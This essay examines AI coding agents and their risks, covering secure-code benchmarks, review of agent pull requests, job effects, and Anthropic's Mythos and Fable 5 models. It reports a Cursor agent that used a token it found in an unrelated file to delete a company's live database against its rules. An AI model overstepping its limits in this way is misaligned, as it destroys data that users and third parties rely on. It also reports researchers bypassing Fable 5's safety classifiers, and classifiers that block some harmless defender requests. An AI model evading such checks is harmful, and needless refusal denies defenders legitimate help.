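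Twenty-two developers said that precautions added to engineering costs, 12 that they made the agent less useful, and 10 that they conflicted with business priorities. Nine had put precautions off because of time pressure. Fifteen described risks they didn't feel responsible for, often because another team had built the component. One developer worried about making the agent's behaviour reproducible but regarded regulatory problems as the organisation's concern.

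But some ranked a risk higher because nobody yet understood how to prevent it, even though that made it harder to work on. One example was the many ways an agent might leak confidential data.

The study supports only part of the argument about competitive races. It shows that developers tend to give less priority to precautions that don't help the product, but time pressure can come from clients or from how quickly models change, not just from rivals. The participants all came from one company and were probably more alert to risk than average. The counts also include only what developers brought up, so the other 26 may have felt time pressure too.

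### How secure agents' code is

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, measured what happens when a firm neither asks for security nor checks for it. They took 150 vulnerabilities from real software, removed the code around each one, and had agents rewrite it at three scales, from a single function to a large part of the program. The instructions described only what the code should do. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked, and a simulated attack checked whether it was secure. For example, a program that unpacks archives may handle ordinary ones correctly but let a malicious one write files outside the destination folder.

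Six leading agents produced working code in 74% to 91% of the 450 tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in only 25% of tasks. The best agent succeeded at all three scales on 12% of the vulnerabilities.

These figures don't mean that three quarters of agents' code is insecure, because Wu and colleagues chose serious weaknesses and favoured cases that needed large repairs. Every flaw had also occurred in a real project, so programmers had already made mistakes on these tasks.

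How secure the models' code is depends heavily on the task. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the leading closed models wrote working and secure code in 56% to 59% of tasks on BaxBench, a test of building the server side of web applications. On SusVibes, which uses past security fixes, the leading models' pass rates were 38 to 44 percentage points higher on functional tests than on security tests. Across 13 models, those better at hard programming problems also tended to write safer code. Better models may therefore make skipping checks less dangerous, but for now a firm that only tests whether its software works will miss many security flaws.

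### How much of it people review

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code through a pull request, which others can review before it becomes part of the program. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents in popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had comments only from AI systems, and people visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

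In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' requests and 30.8% of the humans'. Review was already patchy, so agents may mainly increase the amount of code that passes through it rather than cause people to abandon checks. Duma and colleagues could not count reviewers who read a change and approved it without commenting, and open-source projects do not show what happens inside competing companies.

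Checking an agent's work may also take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on code written by people. The firm or volunteer who reviews the change does that extra work, while whoever started the agent may have spent only a minute on the instructions.

AI reviewers don't yet seem to be a full substitute for human reviewers, though using them is an obvious way to save time. In a sample of 3,109 pull requests, *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects accepted 45% of those reviewed only by AI systems, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. The difference may partly reflect which requests people chose to review, and acceptance doesn't prove that the code was good.

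### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was part of the programming tool Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Many press reports followed, including Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

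According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database on Railway. To do this it used an API token, a kind of password that lets software give commands to Railway, which it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent one command, and Railway deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

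The backups seemed to be gone too, since Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume also deleted its backups. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers had disappeared from the database but were still being charged for their subscriptions. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

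Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company had restored all the deleted data. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. The lasting damage was much smaller than Crane's post suggests, but the rental firms still lost a weekend because of a tool they hadn't chosen.

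When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it said it had guessed that only the staging environment would be affected, and that it had broken the safety rules it had been given. Crane called this a confession. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, warns that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis and so isn't wholly reliable. The command itself, which Railway confirms, is better evidence.

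### Which precautions were available

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway for most of the incident and put off discussing the model's role. Each company, including PocketOS, could have done something to help prevent what happened.

| Party | Possible precaution | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (model developer) | Train the model to ask before deleting data or using a password it has come across | Training makes such actions rarer but can't rule them out |
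| Cursor (system provider) | Block destructive commands or require approval | Hard to recognise every destructive command, and more interruptions |
| Railway (host and tool provider) | Delay deletion and make clear what each token can do | Automated scripts rely on immediate results |
| PocketOS (deployer and user) | Keep the token away from the agent and a recent backup elsewhere | Requires knowing what the token can do, and some extra work |
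| Rental firms (third parties) | Keep their own copy of upcoming bookings | No reason to expect the loss |

Railway probably had the easiest precaution to take. Its website already delayed the deletion of volumes by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but its API did not. Within days of the incident, Railway applied the same delay to the API. Tom's Hardware read Railway's announcement of the change as an apparent admission of some responsibility. An API with no delay made more sense when most commands came from scripts that a programmer had written and tested than it did once Railway was encouraging customers to connect AI agents. According to Crane, Railway had encouraged this again the day before the deletion.

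Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to one project or even one environment, but conceded that the process didn't make this option obvious. The limits Abdelwahab describes for ordinary tokens restrict where a token works but not what it can do there, so even a limited token meant for changing the live service's web addresses might still have been able to delete that service's database.

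Cursor's written rules gave little protection. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, so it arguably didn't cover a deletion command sent to Railway. Cursor also advertised guardrails that could stop actions harmful to live systems, but they didn't stop this one. Crane didn't mention in the post whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask before running commands, which would matter a great deal in dividing the blame.

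PocketOS could have prevented most of the disruption by keeping a daily copy of its database with another company. This would have been worth doing even without an agent, because it also protects against hardware failures and hackers. Crane knew afterwards that Railway's documentation contained the warning about backups, though he considered it buried. As in Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's model, each party could have taken a fairly easy precaution but relied on the other. PocketOS trusted Railway's backups, and Railway trusted its customers to handle their tokens carefully.

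It's harder to say how far competition was to blame. Crane argued that the whole industry was connecting agents to live systems faster than it was making the connections safe. That claim and Railway's promotion of agents before it had fixed its API both fit the theory of adoption races. But the delay was already missing before the rush to agents, and no evidence has emerged that Railway left it out to keep up with a competitor. The deletion directly harmed identifiable businesses, and competitive pressure may have contributed to it.

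### What to expect of the user

Some readers thought PocketOS had only itself to blame. The Daily WTF, a blog about software disasters, agreed that an all-powerful token was a terrible idea but could not believe that the firm had stored one in its code. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Many Reddit commenters apparently felt that this user was also to blame.

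Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, argue that this expects too much of users, because AI companies rely on them as the safety mechanism but often don't give them the means to keep agents safe. For instance, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it assured users that they were always in control because they could approve important actions and interrupt at any time. Passi and Singh respond that being able to interrupt an agent doesn't help users who can't tell when they should.

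They set out four conditions for effective oversight. The user needs to know what the agent can do and how it tends to fail, see what it is doing, control what it may do, and be able to step in before it does damage. Companies concentrate on the last of these, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a clear account of the agent's work. At PocketOS, it was practically impossible to step in once the agent had sent the command. Crane also didn't know how powerful the token was, and could control Railway's API only through the options Railway offered.

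Even a user with plenty of time can struggle to follow an agent's work. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

Checking only the final answer can also miss mistakes. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed an automatic check. The researchers found the mistake only when they examined how the agent had reached the answer.

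These examples show how oversight can fail but not how often. The laboratory's researchers were also testing agents, which gave them an unusual reason to look for mistakes. An ordinary user who has seen an agent succeed a hundred times has less reason to look. Passi and Singh think this can make very reliable agents harder to supervise than unreliable ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that a programmer receives 50 approval requests a day and one in 10,000 would cause a disaster. A dangerous request would arrive about once every 200 working days. Spending 20 seconds reading each request would take about 56 hours over that period, and the programmer would still have to recognise the dangerous one after approving thousands of harmless ones.

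Pull requests offer some indirect evidence of how carefully people review agents' work. Duma and colleagues classed 28% of the comments people left on agents' pull requests as instructions to an AI system, such as an order to fix an error, and 65% as human review. But human review included remarks as brief as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so a recorded review doesn't show that anyone read the code closely. Approval prompts probably get even less attention, because they interrupt people who are trying to finish a task.

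The main reply to Passi and Singh is that users choose how much access to give an agent. They make that choice before the work starts, so it doesn't depend on anyone staying vigilant while the agent runs. After the PocketOS incident, the Freedom of the Press Foundation advised people experimenting with agents to give them extremely limited permissions and to keep redundant backups, either of which takes far less time than reading 10,000 requests.

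The reply is partly right. It seems fair to expect a company that stores other firms' bookings to keep a recent backup elsewhere and to know which passwords its agent can access, but less fair to expect it to know about powers that the host didn't make clear. Tighter limits also make an agent less useful, so a cautious firm may work more slowly than a competitor that doesn't restrict its agents. This creates the same temptation to loosen the limits as in the two-firm game.

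Passi and Singh would move much of the burden to the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them. Builders should make it easy to trace part of a result back to the steps that produced it, and should slow the agent down where a person's judgment matters. Deployers should give the people supervising agents enough time and training, and the authority to stop them, and should secure access to the agent's records before anything goes wrong.

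This works better for a hospital or a bank than for PocketOS. In a very small firm the deployer and the user may be the same person, in which case moving a duty from one to the other changes nothing. A precaution taken by the host helps such a firm more. Railway's 48-hour delay now protects every customer who deletes a volume by mistake, including those who have never thought about what their tokens allow.

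## Entry-level jobs and unequal access to agents

Agents can harm people by making mistakes, as when one deleted PocketOS's database, but also by working well. If a firm gets reliable code or tidy accounts from an agent, it may not replace a junior programmer or bookkeeper who leaves. The graduate who would have got that job misses out without knowing it, even though the firm has dismissed nobody.

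### Why agents could replace more work

Earlier software mostly automated routine work, where someone could write out the steps beforehand. A program could match invoices to payments if the invoices arrived in the expected format, and a junior bookkeeper dealt with the rest. Shavit and colleagues expect agents to make more tasks "routine" because agents can adapt to surprises, gather background information and adjust to a user's preferences. An agent that finds an invoice without an order number can search old emails for it or write to the supplier. Workers may lose out even if no agent can do their whole job, because a skill gives them less security once it becomes common.

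Higher productivity can also create work. Suppose an agent lets each translator at a firm do 25% more, wages are the firm's only cost, and the firm passes on the saving by cutting its price 20%. If the lower price brings in 25% more orders, the firm keeps all its translators, and if orders rise by more than that, it hires. If customers need the same number of contracts translated whatever the price, the firm has no work for a fifth of its translators.

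Agents can also supply expertise that a firm would not otherwise pay for. A three-person exporter that can't afford a customs specialist doesn't replace anyone when it has an agent check its forms, and it may need a fourth employee if its exports grow. A euro-area survey discussed by the Banque de France (2026) found that, in manufacturing and services, firms that use AI more heavily tend to expect faster employment growth, though growing firms may just have more money to spend on AI. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that earlier technologies created enough jobs to offset those they destroyed, but concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect.

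### American payroll data

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from ADP, an American payroll company, to track employment at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records covered 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how far a large language model could take over or speed up the work. Between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

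This doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and ten people who would have joined the first group join the second instead. The first group then has 90 workers and the second has 110, a gap of 18%, but the same number of people have work. In the ADP data, total employment in the age group fell by only about 2%. The shift may still be a loss for someone who trained as an accountant and now works in a warehouse.

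The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young people already in those jobs didn't leave or lose them at a higher rate than before. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and pay barely changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's published data on what people ask its model Claude to do. Youth employment fell in occupations where people tended to hand whole tasks to Claude, but occupations where people mostly used it to help with their own work showed no such pattern. This difference is their most direct evidence that AI contributed to the gap.

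Interest rates and remote work are other possible causes. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Before adjustment, youth employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for interest rates left this figure unchanged, though the adjustment relies on how occupations reacted to rate changes before 2020 and may not capture the effect on office jobs in 2022. Adjusting for remote work reduced the decline to 15 points.

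Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes more difference, halving the gap to 9 points. This smaller figure is the better estimate if something other than AI hurt graduates' jobs, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may affect these jobs because models are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

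The pandemic also distorted hiring. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, lost that lead by November 2022, and then fell roughly 17 points behind. A return to normal alone would not explain that last fall. A more serious problem is that between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a national survey, where the margin of error includes zero. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so the 19% figure probably overstates the national gap.

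### France and Canada

In October 2026 the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris published a study of hiring in more than 1,500 occupations. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* reports that permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds fell by 28.3% between November 2022 and March 2026 in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed. That gap was 20.8 points, compared with 3.8 among people over 50. Firms didn't offset the fall in young people's permanent hires with temporary contracts. ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent contracts in a year.

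Fewer young people also left permanent jobs, so youth employment fell much less than youth hiring did. The researchers used survey answers from about 6,000 firms, nearly 600 of which used AI intensively. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* reports that youth hiring was weaker at these firms than at the others, but their total employment was not significantly lower. The survey measured AI use only in early 2026, long after the difference in hiring appeared, so some firms may have slowed hiring for other reasons and turned to AI later.

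Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had reduced hiring or increased departures. Its study, described in Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, used labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026. Among 15- to 29-year-olds, the hiring rate fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI (from 4% to 3.3%) than in jobs that AI could more easily replace (from 3.2% to 3%). Hiring in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had exceeded 5% around 2020 and 2021, and co-author Tahsin Mehdi suggested that firms were correcting for overhiring.

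### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count young people in full-time jobs, while the French study counts new contracts, which fall when fewer people leave and need replacing. Statistics Canada's youngest group starts at 15, so it includes teenagers with jobs in shops and cafés. Mehdi also mentions American tariffs and rapid population growth, which affected Canadians in all kinds of work and could hide a small effect of AI.

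Even within Canada, the findings depend on the measure used. Economists at the Bank of Canada found that since 2019 it had become harder for unemployed people to find work in highly exposed occupations than in others, but rates of leaving or losing a job stayed similar in both.

Studies also disagree about whether experience protects workers. The credit insurer Coface and a French research group track job vacancies, and in the third quarter of 2026 they found that vacancies grew 12.4% less for every extra 10 points of exposure within the same sector. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports that the slowdown was about as large for posts requiring more than four years' experience (16%) as for those requiring less than one (14%). This is compatible with the American results if experience mainly protects people who already have jobs, because payroll records include senior workers who stay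 in their jobs and vacancy counts don't.

None of these studies separates the effects of agents from those of other AI. Exposure scores estimate what a language model could do, whether as a chatbot or an agent. The hiring gap in the United States opened in 2023, when agents were still experimental. A speaker at a French Assemblée nationale hearing said that only a third of American companies had run even an exploratory project with agents. The American gap for young workers widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, when coding agents spread quickly, but chatbots also improved.

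The studies only partly separate AI's effect on entry-level hiring from that of the business cycle. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that a shortage of openings added 2.9 percentage points to unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds between April 2023 and late 2025. Employers' shift towards AI-related roles and specialised skills added 1.1 points, according to Entrepreneur's *Everyone Blames AI for the Gen Z Job Crisis*. But Coface notes that entry-level hiring fell in the French sectors most exposed to AI while their output kept growing, which an ordinary downturn would not explain. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring somewhat in the United States and France, but it is unclear from the evidence how much of that reduction is due to agents.

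### Access by firm size

Genre and Parpais (2026) reported on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms, carried out between February and April 2026.

| Employees | Firms using generative AI |
|---|---|
| 20–49 | 64% |
| 50–99 | 68% |
| 100–249 | 75% |
| 250–499 | 73% |
| 500–999 | 84% |
| 1,000 or more | 83% |

The survey found a smaller gap between small and large firms than one might expect, but it left out shops, wholesalers and firms with fewer than 20 employees, and it counted firms that were only experimenting. It also covered generative AI in general, so the gap for agents could be wider. For 38% of firms, the main obstacle to greater use was a lack of things to use it for, and only 31% of users had already seen productivity gains.

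A small firm can rent the same model as a multinational. SKEMA Publika's *Artificial intelligence and employment* argues that this weakens organisations that profit from complexity, because one person can now do work that used to require a specialist, such as comparing contracts or drafting an analysis. But a large firm can afford to run more agents and may own data that nobody else has. For example, a village insurance broker and a national insurer could use the same agent to read a claim, but only the insurer could adapt it using a million old claims.

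Shavit and colleagues leave open whether agents will offset these advantages, and so far there is little sign that they have. Research by the standards company BSI found that half of large firms had already cut junior posts because of AI, compared with 30% of small and medium-sized ones (LeMagIT, *43 % des dirigeants français misent sur l'IA pour réduire leurs effectifs*). Large firms may be quicker to turn AI into savings, though they also have more junior posts to cut. Access is also unequal between individuals. Someone who isn't comfortable with computers may gain little from an agent that makes a colleague twice as fast.

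### What the seven practices leave out

Suppose an accounting firm with 12 employees gives an agent the work of a junior who has left, and doesn't hire a replacement. The safety practices applied to the agent don't protect the entry-level job. Testing that shows the agent reconciles accounts reliably makes the decision easier to justify. Approval screens keep a senior accountant in charge of unusual payments, but one person can approve work that several juniors used to do. Cautious defaults protect the firm's money and files. The log lets the firm check the agent's work, and the automatic monitor compares that work with the firm's goals, which include spending less on wages. An identifier links the agent to the firm, but the firm is already known to have made the decision. Switching the agent off would stop its work but wouldn't oblige the firm to fill the post.

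The job would therefore still be gone even if all seven of OpenAI's practices worked perfectly. Negligence law doesn't help either, because the firm had no duty to fill the vacancy and no particular graduate could show that they would have been hired. Shavit and colleagues call for active policy measures to share the benefits of agents broadly, but don't say which measures or who should pay.

### Who could answer for lost jobs

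Employers are the obvious candidates to take responsibility for entry-level jobs, since they decide whom to hire and keep the savings. They will also need experienced staff later, who can only come from today's juniors. Kate Field of BSI accuses business leaders of denying newcomers the opportunities they had themselves by putting short-term productivity first.

However, a firm that keeps training juniors may lose them to a rival. Suppose a trainee costs $20,000 more than an agent over two years, and is then worth $30,000 more than their salary to whoever employs them. Training produces a net gain of $10,000. But if the trainee has an even chance of leaving straight afterwards, the firm expects to recover only $15,000 and loses $5,000 on average. The risk is realistic, since the recruitment company Randstad found that juniors stay in a post for an average of 1.1 years. A levy on all employers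 that refunded firms for training juniors would share the cost, but it would also charge firms that have never used an agent.

Employers could instead be required to report the jobs they cut because of AI, which would give researchers better evidence than exposure scores. But firms would choose which cuts to attribute to AI. DG Trésor warns that they sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies with other causes, and if reporting led to a penalty, they would have reason to blame other causes for cuts that AI did lead to. Aurélien Duthoit of Coface points out that companies can also adjust quietly by postponing hiring or not replacing people who leave. Reports on redundancies might never include these changes.

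Model developers don't know whom their customers would otherwise have hired, but they can see what people use their models for. Anthropic already publishes such data, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues needed to compare handing over a task with getting help on it. Publishing more would cost developers little compared with training a model. But each company's data covers only its own customers, Anthropic relies on Claude to classify its data, and a company could stop publishing if the results became embarrassing. Businesses may also object to revealing how they work, even in aggregate. A common format and a legal duty to publish would solve some of these problems. Publishing the data would still only show where jobs are at risk, without compensating anyone.

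Governments could tax firms that replace people with machines and favour those that combine the two. Tom's Guide's *L'IA, nouvelle ennemie du premier emploi* attributes this idea to the Stanford researchers behind the ADP study. Such a tax would shift to firms part of the loss that now falls on young workers, and could fund their retraining. But replacement would be hard to define. A tax on dismissals would miss most of the change if firms are adjusting by hiring less, and it might discourage them from hiring people they could later have to dismiss. A start-up that used agents from its first day would owe no tax because it would have replaced nobody.

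Support for young jobseekers avoids this problem because nobody has to prove that AI is the reason they are out of work. That matters if, as the St. Louis estimate suggests, most of the rise in youth unemployment has other causes. However, taxpayers would pay for the support while firms keep their savings from AI. More classroom training might not help much either, because young people's employment has grown more slowly in the occupations that rely most on formally taught knowledge. New entrants lack experience, and a subsidy for first jobs would give them some, though the government would also be paying for people whom firms would have hired anyway.

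## Claude Mythos Preview and the balance between attackers and defenders

Agents can save labour for criminals as well as firms. Computer security depends partly on the cost of attacking relative to the cost of defending, known as the offence-defence balance. If breaking into a company's network takes $10,000 of skilled work and the data inside is worth $5,000, few criminals will bother. If agents cut the cost to $100, the company becomes a target even though its defences haven't changed.

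Shavit and colleagues use the monitoring of networks for attacks as an example. Human analysts can keep up only because attackers are human too, which limits how many attacks they can launch. Suppose 100 attackers each launch one attack a day, and ten analysts can each investigate ten a day. If agents let each attacker launch 100 a day, the analysts can investigate only 1% of the 10,000 attacks. Agents that handled the other 99% would restore the balance, and if monitoring became cheaper than producing new attacks, defenders would end up better off than they started. Shavit and colleagues don't predict which side will gain, but they recommend investing in technology that favours defenders and point out that agents are themselves something new to defend.

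Much of the recent argument is about flaws in software. An attacker needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw they could take advantage of, and an exploit, which is a working method for doing so. A defender has to find the flaw, write a fix (a patch) and get everyone who uses the software to install it. Finding flaws is the easiest of these jobs to automate, and it helps both attackers and defenders.

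### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public and instead gave selected organisations access through *Project Glasswing* (2026), so that they could secure their software before other companies built similar models. The think tank IAPS calls this kind of arrangement "differential access" (*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*).

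The eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to search for flaws in their own code and in open-source software, and test their systems with simulated attacks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

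The early finds included a flaw that had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another flaw, 16 years old, was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members from over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water and healthcare. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also joined, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations*.

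### How large the gain was

Restricting a model makes sense only if it can do something that models already on sale can't. Critics doubted that Claude Mythos Preview could, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* notes that the security expert Bruce Schneier called the announcement a marketing stunt.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and combined about fifteen tests into one index. Most of the tests measure how well a model develops exploits. The leading models' scores had risen roughly linearly since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally capable because they had seen results for an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, or from tests on which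 both models scored close to the maximum. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) had reported outside testing that suggested a different OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was as powerful as Mythos Preview.

The gain in finding flaws is much less clear. Serious vulnerabilities made public at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing had also given defenders a lot of free computing, and earlier models might have found the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring files, had already scanned their code with several other AI systems. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl is among the most heavily checked programs, so this was an unusually hard test. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main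 advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious.

The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But as Quinn reported for the news site Digit, the institute couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

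These results give some support to the restriction. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, which models already on the market did well. Attackers also need exploits, and Mythos Preview was furthest ahead at writing them. Withholding the model therefore probably denied more to attackers than to defenders, although defenders also use working exploits to prove that reported flaws are real.

### From finding flaws to fixing them

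Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. Based on a survey of some of the partners, CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities of all kinds between April and July, but not how many of them the partners have fixed.

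More is known about open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relays that, as of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches. This count was early, since developers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

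The backlog has since grown. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, with only 217 marked as fixed. Of those fixes, 15 had appeared since September. Its author, Patrick Garrity, thought it looked like "a staggering failure".

Garrity works for a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. The comparison is too harsh because the 37,966 findings include everything the models flagged, before anyone checked it. Anthropic had verified about 5,500 flaws by early October, and measured against those, the share fixed is about 4%. The record probably also misses some fixes, since Garrity had separately tracked 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. Even so, most of the verified flaws still seem to be open.

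Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of checked findings were real, because the number of duplicates had jumped from two to 1,670 in two months. In the glossary published with the figures, Anthropic (2026) counts a finding as real even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainer decides not to fix it. This definition answers part of Garrity's doubt, but it also means that a high rate doesn't show the reports were useful to the people who received them. Duplicates are also worrying because if other researchers can find a flaw before it is patched, criminals can too.

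Maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, have to do most of this work. Suppose a volunteer has ten hours a week for a project and receives 20 reports. If each report takes an hour to check, and half are real and take six hours each to fix, the work will take 80 hours, or eight weeks. The Hand rule would favour making these fixes because the software may have millions of users, but it doesn't account for how much time a volunteer has.

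In October, Anthropic launched an opt-in scanner for open-source projects, which leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Curl's developers rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received, confirmed six as minor and had not yet assessed the other nine.

Anthropic helps mostly by providing free use of its models. Its $4 million in donations would be less than $4,000 per project if divided among the 1,000-odd projects it had scanned by May. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reported another $35 million in August, also in credits. Models can also write patches, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview for this, but somebody still has to check that a patch doesn't break anything. Patching is easier for companies that employ programmers. Business customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with a publicly available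 Claude model, largely because they were fixing their own code.

### Fable 5 and the Commerce Department's order

For the first two months, until June, Anthropic alone decided who could use the model, although it discussed the matter with US officials.

| Date (2026) | Who decided | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic | About 150 more are to join |
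| 9 June | Anthropic | The public gets Fable 5, and vetted partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce Department | Foreign nationals lose access to both, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | US government | Some American organisations may use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce Department | The controls end, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
| 6 October | Anthropic, with the US government for the most sensitive work | Access is divided into three tiers |

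On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with safeguards added. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months had passed since the company judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get around the new safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly, but Anthropic itself set the standard and judged whether it had met it.

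The main safeguard is a set of smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that look for dangerous security requests and divert them to an older model. Anthropic set the classifiers to be overcautious, so they also flag some harmless requests. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. The other sessions may well include those of defenders, whose requests can look like an attacker's. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had trouble getting help from commercial models while handling a security incident.

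Three days after the release, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it was switching off both models for all customers to make sure it complied. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately. The order was meant to improve security, but it also took Mythos 5 away from the American defenders who had been using it.

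Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several vulnerabilities and write a demonstration for one of them. Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could produce the demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. The government's letter to Anthropic didn't give detailed reasons, which makes the government's side harder to assess. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's unwillingness to address the concerns. Dozens of cybersecurity leaders questioned the restrictions, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic,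 Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026).

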